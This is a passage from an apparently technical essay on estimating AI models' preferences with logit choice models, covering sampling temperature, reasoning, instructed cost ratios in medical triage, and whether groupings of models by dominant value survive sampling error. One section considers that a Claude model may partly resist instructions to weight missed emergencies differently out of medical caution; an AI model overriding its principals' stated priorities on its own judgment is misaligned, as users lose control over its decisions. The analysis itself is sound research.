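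A weight can be hard to interpret even when the choice model includes an explicit noise term. The inequality weight was close to zero in both the tests and the games. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) also separated noise from preferences, but found that other open-weight models showed a stronger aversion to inequality than people typically do. In that study, each AI model divided a fixed sum between itself and another party, and most split it about evenly. An AI model that only maximizes the total has no reason to prefer one split of a fixed sum over another, so an even split looks like aversion to inequality. Many of the choices in the tests by Abels and colleagues change the total, and an AI model that maximizes it will appear to weight both people equally and to be indifferent to the gap between them. When Cook and colleagues disguised the social context, for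 instance by presenting the division as a currency exchange, the AI models kept more for themselves.

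## Experiments that change the noise or the weights on purpose

Choices alone cannot show whether an AI model's large coefficients come from stronger values or more consistent answers. An experimenter can test a method for separating the two by deliberately changing only the noise or only the weights. The estimated relative weights should stay the same when only the noise changes, and the estimates should change to match when only the weights do. This test is stricter than comparing different AI models because the experimenter knows what the answer should be.

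### Temperature as an inverse scale parameter

The simplest way to change the noise is to change the sampling temperature. Suppose an AI model answers with a single token, A or B, and its internal scores for the two tokens are z_A and z_B. At temperature T, the software picks each token with a probability proportional to e^(z/T). The rest of the vocabulary affects both probabilities equally and cancels from the odds:

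ln[P(A)/P(B)] = (z_A − z_B)/T

If the log-odds are α(V_A − V_B) at temperature 1, they are (α/T)(V_A − V_B) at temperature T. The preference weights inside V do not change, so temperature acts as an inverse scale parameter.

At a temperature of 0.2, for instance, the erratic evacuation model's coefficients change from −0.6 and −0.4 to −3 and −2, the same as the steady model's at a temperature of 1. The two models would then make every choice with the same probability. No temperature makes the third evacuation model (−0.6 and −1.2) match the steady model, because it gives cost more weight than casualties.

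Temperature also divides any bias towards one answer position, so changing it cannot reveal a preference hidden by that bias. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how AI booking agents respond to price, quality and brand, retested five position-locked models at a temperature of 0.7. Four stayed locked. The fifth, Qwen3 0.6B, no longer counted as locked, but sampling had made its position bias noisier without revealing much of a preference. The refitted choice model explained its answers much less well than those of two comparison models (a pseudo-R² of 0.031, against 0.114 and 0.280).

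The price coefficient grew in Gemma3 4B, one of the comparison models, and *PriceBench* describes this as a change in scale. But more sampling noise would normally shrink a coefficient, so the change may not be only in scale.

Other sampling settings do not follow the formula. A common one, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, as *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) explains. With a threshold of 0.95, the steady evacuation model would always choose the plan with fewer casualties at equal cost, because that answer has a probability of 95.3%. Its 88% preference for the cheaper plan would not change. Top-p therefore distorts relative weights, and researchers who use temperature to change the scale should turn top-p off.

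### What temperature 0 leaves behind

As T approaches zero, α/T grows without limit. If the wording is fixed and the equation is right, the logit then has no finite estimate, as happened when Gemini always booked the cheaper hotel room.

Having few answers causes much the same problem. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, asked GPT-4o to choose between two brands of diapers, or neither, while the price of one brand varied from 25 to 40 cents. They ran each of the 16 prices 1,000 times at a temperature of 1 and used 13 of the prices for estimation. The full data gave a price coefficient of −0.463. When they drew only one answer per price, the estimates averaged −8.754, and with two answers they still averaged −0.846. A few answers often show a clean switch from one brand to the other, which leads a logit model to estimate extreme sensitivity to price. When they used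 GPT-4o's answer probabilities instead, a single run per price gave an average of −0.468.

Setting the temperature to 0 also does not remove sensitivity to wording. If a change of wording adds s to the log-odds at temperature 1, the log-odds at temperature T are (V_A − V_B + s)/T, taking α as 1. Lowering T therefore does not change which option is more likely under each wording. Suppose the steady model's log-odds for saving lives over saving money average 1 at temperature 1, but vary across wordings with a standard deviation of 2. The model chooses to save lives under 69% of the wordings at temperature 0 and in 65% of its answers at temperature 1, so removing all the sampling noise hardly makes the pooled answers more consistent.

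Some studies, including the hotel experiment by Reusens and colleagues, report finite coefficients at temperature 0. The coefficients stay finite because factors the equation leaves out, such as order effects, still act as error.

### When the model writes before it answers

The formula assumes that the first token is the answer. If the AI model reasons first, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and the choice probability becomes an average over everything the model might have written:

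P(A) = sum over texts r of P(r) × P(A after r)

Temperature affects both the noise and the weights, and changing it can reverse a preference. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, an AI model begins its reasoning with "Cost" 40% of the time, "Lives" 30% and "Casualties" 30%. If it saves money whenever it begins with "Cost" and saves lives otherwise, it saves lives 60% of the time. Halving the temperature squares the three probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which lowers the figure to 53%. At a temperature of 0.25 it is 39%, and at 0 the model always saves money because "Cost" is the most likely first word.

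Sun and Zhang found signs that temperature acts through the earlier words. GPT-4o usually wrote a phrase such as "I would choose" before naming a brand. Sun and Zhang varied the temperature from 0 to 1.8 at one price. Below 1, the leading brand won more often than it did at 1, as a change of scale predicts. Above 1, the brands' shares became more even, and so did the model's probabilities when it named a brand. Temperature does not alter those probabilities directly, so the change must have come from the preceding text.

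They conclude that temperatures other than 1 may bias average answers. A change in the average doesn't harm comparisons of relative weights if it comes only from the scale. The shift in the underlying probabilities is more worrying, but a test at a single price cannot show whether it changed any relative weight.

Forcing a one-word answer makes the formula apply again but changes the behaviour under study. When Sun and Zhang did this, GPT-4o's choices switched more sharply as the price rose. Price was the only attribute that varied, so the sharper switch could reflect either less noise or a greater weight on price.

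### Temperature experiments

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, varied temperature to test a measure of how closely an AI model's choices follow expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of an option's possible outcomes. The measure is the scale parameter α in a logit model that sets the worst outcome's utility to 0 and the best outcome's to 1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose which insurance claims to investigate and which urns to gamble on. Each made about 300 choices per task at each of five temperatures.

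| AI model and task | Change in α per unit of temperature | 90% interval | Probability that α falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 99% |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 77% |

GPT-4o's α fell as expected, but by less than the one-token formula predicts. In the urn task, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 should have cut α to a fifth, but it only halved, from 107 to 52. At temperature 0, where the formula puts no upper limit on α, the estimate was 110. An additional source of error that does not depend on temperature, such as an equation that only roughly describes how GPT-4o values the gambles, would explain both results. If the variances of the two errors add, the estimates at 0 and 1.5 imply values of about 103, 83 and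 69 at the three temperatures in between. The actual estimates were 107, 100 and 84, and the implied values fall well within their wide margins of error.

The data are inconclusive on whether Claude's α responds to temperature. Helzner calculates that the insurance experiment could reliably detect only a slope of about 36 or more, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. The two models' slopes are also hard to compare because Anthropic's interface allows temperatures only up to 1, while GPT-4o was tested up to 1.5.

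The same temperature change can have different visible effects on different models, because temperature divides each model's own internal scores. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowers a choice probability from 88% to 79% if the log-odds start at 2, but only from 99.99% to 99.9% if they start at 10. Helzner therefore warns against treating temperature as equivalent across providers.

The experiment also carries out only half of the test described above. It shows that α responds to noise, but its estimates of the models' beliefs and utilities were too imprecise to show that the relative weights stay constant. Each model also wrote new assessments of the claims and urns at every temperature before choosing among them, so the descriptions of the options changed along with the noise.

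Other studies have checked whether preferences stay in the same order. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a mean utility to each outcome and found that the means at different temperatures correlated above 0.99 for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. For GPT-4o, the number of answers per question mattered more than the temperature. But the formula already predicts this stability, because the models answered with a single letter and a common multiplier doesn't affect a correlation. The outcomes also range from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth, so the correlation could stay high even if many similar outcomes changed places.

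*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) let the AI models reason before answering, which makes its result more informative. Llama 3.3 70B compared 15 countries on traits such as culture and democracy at six temperatures from 0 to 1. Its preferences changed significantly in 8 of 150 comparisons, about what chance would produce at the 5% level. When the researchers changed the task around the question, for instance from a news article to a Reddit post, 22 of 60 comparisons (37%) showed a significant change.

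*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, likewise found no significant difference between temperature 0 and the developers' recommended settings for any of 11 models. Turning on reasoning left 90% to 97% of the choices unchanged. The reversal in the "Cost" and "Lives" example is therefore possible but does not seem common. However, rankings are a coarse check, because a relative weight could fall from 1.5 to 1.1 without changing the order of the two attributes.

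### Changing the weights

No setting controls an AI model's preference weights, so researchers have to change them indirectly, for example through training. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,196 preference questions to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, with six simulated citizens voting on each question. The training target was the share of votes, so when the vote was 4–2, the model was trained to choose the winner 67% of the time. This changes the scale as well as the weights, because a more divided assembly would make the model's choices more erratic. Their accuracy test counted only whether the trained model agreed with the majority, so it cannot separate the two changes.

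A change in the prompt can also alter relative weights, as Chupilkin's alignment-test sentence seems to have done. Trhlik and colleagues measured a similar effect on exchange rates between outcomes, using "no change" as the zero point so that any scale factor shared by the values cancels out. Across five contexts, the largest exchange rate for a typical pair of outcomes was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of that gap is estimation error, since five noisy estimates would differ even if context had no effect. The experiment also can't show whether the method recovers the right amount of change, because nobody knows how much a context such as a Reddit post should change the value of a life.

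In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave AI models a numerical ratio for how bad it is to miss an emergency compared with sending a patient to the emergency department unnecessarily. They used seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, and 1,248 variants of medical cases. In separate queries, they asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and for a decision.

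If p is that probability and R the cost of a missed emergency relative to an unnecessary referral, the logit model is

log-odds of referral = α[Rp − (1 − p)]

The log-odds are zero when p = 1/(1 + R), whatever the value of α. With a ratio of 10, the model should refer any patient whose probability exceeds 9%. Finding the probability above which the model is more likely than not to refer therefore recovers R. A more erratic model should give the same ratio, but with less precision.

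Yamin and colleagues tested six models, each at three reasoning levels. When the GPT and DeepSeek models reasoned, their recovered ratios tracked the instructed ratio closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4's did so even with minimal reasoning. With little or no reasoning, the ratios for GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely changed, and these models weighted missed emergencies heavily whatever the prompt specified. The ratios for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted in the right direction at every reasoning level, but covered a narrower range than the instructed ones.

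### Why a recovered range might be compressed

Ordinary choice noise probably doesn't explain Claude's narrow range, because α cancels. Random error in the stated probabilities would not explain it either. This error flattens the curve relating decisions to probabilities, which tends to push the estimated threshold further from the average patient and make the ratios *more* extreme.

A systematic mismatch between the stated probabilities and the ones that guide the decisions could compress the range. For example, if the log-odds of each stated probability are half those behind the decision, an AI model that follows the instruction perfectly will have a recovered ratio of √R instead of R.

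Claude could also be following the instruction only partly. If it moves halfway, on a logarithmic scale, from a default ratio of 5 to the instructed ratio R, the recovered ratio is √(5R).

| Instructed ratio | Correct threshold | Recovered ratio if stated probabilities are too moderate | Recovered ratio if the model goes halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.32 | 0.71 |
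| 1 | 50% | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 17% | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9% | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 10 | 22 |

Both explanations compress the recovered ratios to the same degree, but around different points. The recovered and instructed ratios agree at 1 if the model states moderate probabilities, and at the model's default ratio if it partially resists the instruction. A constant bias in the stated probabilities would move the point of agreement, making the two explanations harder to tell apart.

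Claude may be resisting the instructions out of medical caution. That could explain why it does not fully obey an instruction to treat missed emergencies as unimportant, but not why it also falls short when told to treat them as 100 times worse. Claude's difficulty is probably not in converting a ratio into a threshold either, because Yamin and colleagues got similar results when they stated the threshold directly.

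The estimation method is fragile at the extremes, where a threshold of 1% implies a ratio of 99 and a threshold of 3% implies 32. If an AI model never states a probability below 5%, thresholds of 1% and 4% lead to the same referrals, so a ratio of 99 is indistinguishable from a ratio of 24. But the same method recovered most of the range for the GPT and DeepSeek models on the same cases, so this weakness cannot fully explain Claude's results unless Claude's stated probabilities are less suited to the method.

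Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated against the doctors' judgements. This does not matter here if the models' decisions use the same flawed probabilities, but a result from Sun and Zhang gives some reason to doubt that they do. When asked for its probability of choosing a diaper brand, GPT-4o gave 42% to 49% at every price, although its actual choices varied widely. This evidence is only suggestive, because predicting one's own choice is a different task from judging a patient's risk. A direct test would put the probability in the prompt, for example by telling the model that the patient has a 7% chance of needing emergency care. If Claude's range remained compressed, a mismatch in stated probabilities could not be the cause.

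The cause matters when comparing the models' defaults, which ranged from moderate to strong priority for avoiding missed emergencies. If one model's stated probabilities are accurate and another's are too moderate, as in the table, a true default ratio of 25 would appear as 25 for the first and 5 for the second. A researcher can avoid this problem by finding the instructed ratio at which each model refers the same share of patients as it does without instruction. In the example, that ratio is 25 for both models, and partial resistance to the instruction would not change it. This method doesn't require stated probabilities, but it assumes that being given a ratio doesn't itself make a model more or less cautious. It also fails for models that ignore the instruction, because every ratio then produces the same referrals.

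## Do groupings by dominant factor survive?

Some published groupings of AI models by dominant factor hold up after allowing for noise, but others are based on differences too small to support them. The studies seldom report how uncertain a model's top factor is, so checking a grouping requires recalculation. The recalculations below are not from the studies. They use published figures, many of them rounded, and most are approximate.

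### Distances between profiles

Grouping models by their whole profile requires a measure of the distance between profiles. The usual measure, straight-line distance, reflects both response noise and priorities. Suppose a logit analysis gives casualty and cost coefficients, ignoring signs, of 2 and 1 for model A, 0.5 and 0.25 for model B, and 0.25 and 0.5 for model C. A and B have the same priorities, while C puts cost first.

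| Pair | Straight-line distance | Difference in log ratio | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.68 | 0 | 0° |
| A and C | 1.82 | 1.39 | 37° |
| B and C | 0.35 | 1.39 | 37° |

Clustering on the raw coefficients would join B and C first, because both have coefficients close to zero. The log ratio and the angle both pair A with B. The log ratio compares relative weights on a scale where 2 and ½ are equally far from 1. The angle treats each set of coefficients as an arrow and compares the directions, which also works with more than two attributes.

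The angle and the ratio both become unreliable for very noisy models. If every coefficient has a standard error of 0.2, A's direction is uncertain by about 5° and B's and C's by about 20° each, so the 37° between B and C is only 1.3 standard errors. The ratio is even less reliable. If B's cost coefficient comes out one standard error too low, its ratio rises from 2 to 10. A model that answers at random still gets an angle, which could be any angle. Noisy models therefore scatter when compared by angle, whereas they cluster near zero when compared by raw distance. Measuring B's direction as precisely as A's would take about 16 times as many answers from B.

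Bin Ahmad and Takemoto clustered 52 models on raw AMCEs, so noisy models bunch together on their map. A model whose effects had exactly human proportions but were a fifth of the size would be about 0.9 from people on their distance measure, as far away as the median proprietary model, even though its angle to people would be zero.

One of the main contrasts on the map still holds. For four attributes (species, gender, fitness, and pedestrians against passengers), the paper gives rounded AMCEs for people, for GPT-4, and for a group of three Claude models (3 Sonnet, 3 Opus and 3.5 Haiku). On these figures, GPT-4's profile is closer to the human one than the Claude group's is, both by angle (32° against 56°) and by straight-line distance (0.66 against 1.09). Sampling error matters little, since even 10,000 scenarios give each AMCE a standard error of roughly 0.025. A proper check would use logit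 coefficients and allow for bias towards "Case 1" or "Case 2". The responses and AMCEs for every model are public, so anyone could attempt this.

The value counts that Zhang and colleagues compared have a similar weakness, because longer answers can raise every count. Dividing each count by the model's total would remove this effect.

The number of groups also depends on the similarity threshold the researcher chooses. When Seror linked models with a similarity of at least 25%, six of the seven formed one fully connected group. At 35%, only three models still formed a fully connected group, and neither Llama model was linked to any other model.

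### The wrong factor in first place

Labelling each model by its top factor avoids the need to calculate distances between models, but the label is sensitive to sampling error. If a model's two largest weights truly differ by one standard error of the estimated difference, the wrong factor will rank first about 16% of the time. In a study of 20 such models, about three would get the wrong label, and the chance that all 20 labels are right is only 3%. If the study were repeated, about five labels would change even if the models stayed the same.

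These errors are more common among noisy models, because a noisy model's top two weights are fewer standard errors apart than a steady model's, even when both have the same relative weights. The mislabeled models can then look like a distinct type. Suppose a study asks four models like the erratic evacuation model and four like the steady one about 200 random pairs each. All eight give lives the most weight, but chance reverses the estimated order of the top two weights about a quarter of the time for an erratic model and 1% to 2% of the time for a steady one.

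| Models that the study labels cost-first | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| One | 42% |
| Two | 22% |
| Three | 6% |
| Four or more | Under 1% |

One or two exceptions among eight models would therefore be no evidence of different priorities, but an even split would be.

Leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a set of tasks, have the same problem. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how often each model would hold each rank if the benchmark had drawn different tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, two models tied for first with 79.2%. Their estimated probabilities of leading were only 30.5% and 29.0%, compared with 26.4% for the model in third place. The analysis could not separate the top 13 of the 173 models. Selection also inflates the winner's score, in this case by an estimated 0.9 points. The same inflation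 affects a dominant factor, because it is selected for having the largest estimate. If two factors have equal true effects, the larger estimate will exceed the truth by an average of 0.56 standard errors.

Their method is a variant of the bootstrap, which redraws the tasks at random with repeats allowed and ranks the models again each time. The ordinary bootstrap draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains and is overconfident when the leaders are nearly tied, because it treats a chance gap as real. Xu and colleagues draw 268 tasks instead of 500, which makes the noise larger relative to the gap, and then rescale the estimated inflation to the full sample. If two factors had exactly equal effects, about one study in ten using the ordinary bootstrap would give one of them at least a 95% probability of leading. With the smaller draws, about one study in forty would.

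### The war experiment

Chupilkin's war experiment lets us test whether the alignment-test sentence changed priorities and whether the 20 models have different priorities. If the sentence had changed only the noise, all five standardized effects would have shrunk by the same factor. The table shows each effect with the sentence divided by the same effect without it. The ranges are calculated from the published 95% intervals for the changes, assuming the baseline effects are exact. The fourth column shows each baseline effect multiplied by 0.74, the single factor that fits best.

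| Attribute | Ratio | Approximate range | Effect if all shrank equally | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.69 | 0.59 to 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Domestic support | 0.50 | 0.22 to 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Civilian victims | 1.09 | 0.93 to 1.23 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Military victims | 0.36 | 0.12 to 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.28 | 0.03 to 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

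Civilian victims are the clear exception, as their range overlaps with none of the others. Noise alone does not produce this pattern, and it is unlikely to produce nine changes of label. If the sentence had only added noise, a model with the average profile would have had about a 2% chance of switching from success to civilian victims, which implies fewer than one switch among the 17 models that put success first. This estimate is rough because models with a narrower lead for success would have switched more often.

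The ratio of 1.09 does not mean that the models cared more about civilians. Effects here are measured in units of the ratings' total spread, which falls when success stops mattering. If the success effect had vanished and nothing else had changed, the standardized civilian effect would still have risen from 0.81 to 0.99.

The noise also seems to have changed. Based on the pooled effects, the five attributes explain about 63% of the variance without the sentence and 38% with it. But the fall has at least two other possible explanations. First, averaging over models hides effects that differ between them. If one model has effects of 1.5 and 0.1 for two attributes and another has 0.1 and 1.5, the attributes explain 57% of the variance in each model, but the averaged effects imply only 32%. Second, ratings can't go below zero. If a perfectly consistent model gives the same positive rating whenever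 three conditions are all met, and zero otherwise, the separate effects explain 43% of its variance.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose ratings fell almost to zero, had the largest drop in the success effect (1.31 standard deviations). Without it, the average drop would be 0.29 instead of 0.34, and the average rise in the civilian effect would be 0.09 instead of 0.06. So this model alone did not create the pattern, though other models' ratings may also have been close to zero.

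The three models that put civilians first at baseline probably do have different relative weights from the other 17. If all 20 models had the pooled profile, success would lead civilian victims by 0.33, with a standard error of about 0.10, and sampling error would reverse that lead about three times in 10,000. Even if every model were so erratic that the attributes explained only 20% of its ratings, we would expect about two of the 20 to put civilians first.

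The split of 12 to eight under the alignment sentence is much weaker evidence. The pooled effects there differ by only 0.09, with a standard error of about 0.12. If all 20 models shared that profile, about five would put success first by chance, and eight or more would do so in about 7% of studies. Both calculations count all unexplained variation as sampling error. If a model's ten ratings of each scenario nearly agree, the true error is smaller and both splits are stronger evidence. The individual ratings, which Chupilkin says he will share before publication, would settle this.

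### Universalism against security

Of Lee's eight models, four rank universalism highest and four rank security highest. In four of the eight, the top two values are less than 5 points apart. Lee treats the order within each model as robust because the intervals around each win rate are narrow, but their correct width depends on how much independent information the five rewrites of each setting add. If the five rewrites count as one observation, each win rate rests on 567 observations instead of 2,835, and the intervals should be wider.

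| Model | First value | Lead over second | Lead in standard errors | Minimum share of direct choices won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Universalism | 14.5 points | 7.0 | 30% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Universalism | 9.1 | 5.3 | 56% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | Universalism | 4.9 | 2.9 | 42% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Universalism | 4.4 | 2.7 | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Lite | Security | 3.2 | 1.7 | 8% |
| Mimo V2 Flash | Security | 4.2 | 2.1 | 7% |
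| GPT-5 Nano | Security | 11.0 | 6.8 | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Security | 12.0 | 5.4 | 0% |

Universalism and security are the top two values, in either order, for every model except Grok, whose second value is self-direction. Counting the rewrites as one observation is cautious because they do not always agree. If answers to two rewrites had a correlation of 0.5, Gemini's lead would be 2.2 standard errors. Sampling error therefore casts real doubt on Gemini's label, less on Mimo's, and only a little on the rest. Even on the cautious figures, a new study of the same size would reproduce all eight labels nearly four times in five.

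A more serious problem is that win rates barely reflect the direct choices between the two values. If Gemini went from choosing security over universalism 60% of the time to 40%, the gap between the two win rates would change by only 4.4 points, though that would still be enough to move Gemini to the other group. The labels also depend on which eight other values are on the list.

Very high win rates do limit the possible results of the direct choices between security and universalism, as the last column shows. GPT-5 Nano chose security in 97.0% of the scenarios that offered it. Even if security won every time against the eight other values, it must have beaten universalism at least 73% of the time to average 97.0% (9 × 97.0 − 8 × 100 = 73). By the same calculation, Gemma must have chosen universalism over security at least 56% of the time. For the other six models, the published win rates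 are not enough to determine which of the two values won more of the direct choices.

The limits are tighter in defence scenarios. GPT-5 Nano must have chosen security over universalism at least 98% of the time, Gemini 82%, Qwen 80%, DeepSeek 67%, Mimo 62% and Grok 56%, while Claude chose universalism over security at least 68% of the time. Only for Gemma do the limits leave open which value it chose more often. Each figure covers just 45 answers in nine settings, so the lower ones could be due to chance, but the contrast between Claude and GPT-5 Nano is hard to dismiss. The published figures therefore support a grouping better in defence than they do overall, though a different one.

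Publishing the direct choices would be simple and would answer the question readers have. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) takes a similar approach to ranking language models, putting confidence intervals around the differences between pairs and deriving the possible ranks from those. Lee's design pits security against universalism in only 63 settings, too few to detect a moderate preference reliably. Detecting a 60:40 preference four times in five would take about 200 separate scenarios, which should be the same for every model.

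Lee's rankings of evidence types are less secure than the rankings of values. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, chose lived experience 77.0% of the time and patterns or warning signs 75.8% of the time, a gap of half a standard error on the cautious count. In five of the eight models, the top two types are within one standard error of each other. Even if all 2,835 answers were independent, four of those five gaps would be below two standard errors. Lee sorts most of the models into two groups, one favouring formal scientific evidence and the other favouring patterns and experience. The models at the extremes differ widely, since GPT-5 Nano chose systematic reviews 96.9% of the time and Claude did not have them in its top three. But Gemma's place in the second group depends on a difference of only 2.6 points.

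### Several rankings inside one model

A dominant factor may also be an average that few individual answers follow. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. The tasks were choosing whom a car should sacrifice, which joke is funnier, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. They then fitted a mixture of rankings:

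P(i over j) = sum over k of π_k × [ε_k/2 + (1 − ε_k) × F(θ_ik − θ_jk)]

Here π_k is the share of answers that follow ranking k, θ_ik is the value of item i in that ranking, F is the logistic function, and ε_k is the lapse rate. On the car dilemmas, one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's required the equivalent of 4.9 and human answers required 2.6. Two models with different average rankings sometimes shared an underlying ranking.

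When models switch between rankings, a small difference in how often they use each one can put them in different groups. Suppose two models both switch between a ranking that puts lives first and one that puts cost first. One uses the lives-first ranking 60% of the time and the other 40%, so a study with enough data would put them in opposite groups. Yet two users of the same model would get the same ranking 52% of the time, and two users of different models would get the same ranking 48% of the time. The labels correctly describe each model's average but barely help predict a single answer.

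The evidence that the rankings represent different values is weaker than the evidence that one ranking is not enough. Chawla and colleagues show that the inconsistencies are too large for any single ranking with independent and identically distributed noise, even within one wording and one order. But some comparisons may be harder than others, which can also make the inconsistencies this large. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge two more alternative explanations, comparison on several dimensions and correlated noise. In a factual task about city populations, it took the equivalent of 4.9 rankings to account for OLMo 3 7B's answers, even though there is only one right answer, so patchy knowledge can be mistaken for several points of view.

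### Testing a grouping

A researcher who wants to claim that AI models fall into groups with different priorities could proceed as follows.

1. **Check for position lock.** Ask every question in both orders, and work out the share of dilemmas on which each model is locked. Won and colleagues recommend comparing this share, with its uncertainty, to what an indifferent model would produce by chance. The chance share is (1 − t)²/2, where t is the chance of an exact tie within one order. It is 34% with 20 answers in each order and 28% with 10. If a model is clearly locked, report its results on the remaining dilemmas separately. Use comparable access for every model too, because Claude Opus 4.8 changed sides on four of 18 dilemmas when Won and colleagues moved it from a subscription client to the direct interface. For yes/no questions, check as well for the tendency to affirm that Huang measured.

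2. **Fit each model separately.** Include a term for answer position, and calculate the standard errors from the number of distinct scenarios, not the number of answers. Report relative weights with their intervals. A high reliability score does not replace this step. Meyer and colleagues found that the apparent reliability of 29 psychological instruments, when given to AI models, depended almost entirely on how many items set the trait against the response bias.

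3. **Test whether the weights are proportional.** The Swait–Louviere test does this for two or more models. If it does not reject proportional weights, and the intervals are narrow enough to rule out differences that matter, there are no groups to find. If the intervals are wide, the study needs more scenarios.

4. **Simulate models with shared weights and different noise.** Take the pooled fit from the previous step, in which all the models have the same relative weights but each has its own scale, position bias and lapse rate. Generate artificial answers to the same scenarios with the same number of repeats, including random departures for each scenario, and put them through the original analysis. After 1,000 rounds, compare the real grouping with the artificial ones, for instance by the size of the smaller group or the distance between group averages. Kriegmair and Wulff did something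 similar for their word ratings. They generated 100 artificial data sets without any differences between models on particular words, and the share of variance that their method wrongly attributed to such differences stayed below 0.033%, compared with 16.9% in the real data.

5. **Report the probability that each factor leads.** Redraw the scenarios in the way that Xu and colleagues redraw tasks, keeping all the models' answers to a scenario together, then refit and count how often each factor comes first. Add the results of direct choices between the top two. Fix in advance the probability that a model needs to join a group, and leave the others unassigned.

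For Lee's value rankings, I used a normal approximation to the last step and again counted the five rewrites as one observation. Security then has an 87% probability of ranking first in Gemini 3 Flash Lite and 93% in Mimo V2 Flash. Universalism has a probability of about 96% of ranking first in DeepSeek V3.2 and 97% in Qwen 3.5, and the top value in the other four models is practically certain. If assigning a model to a group requires a probability of 95%, the even split becomes four models with universalism first, two with security first and two unassigned.
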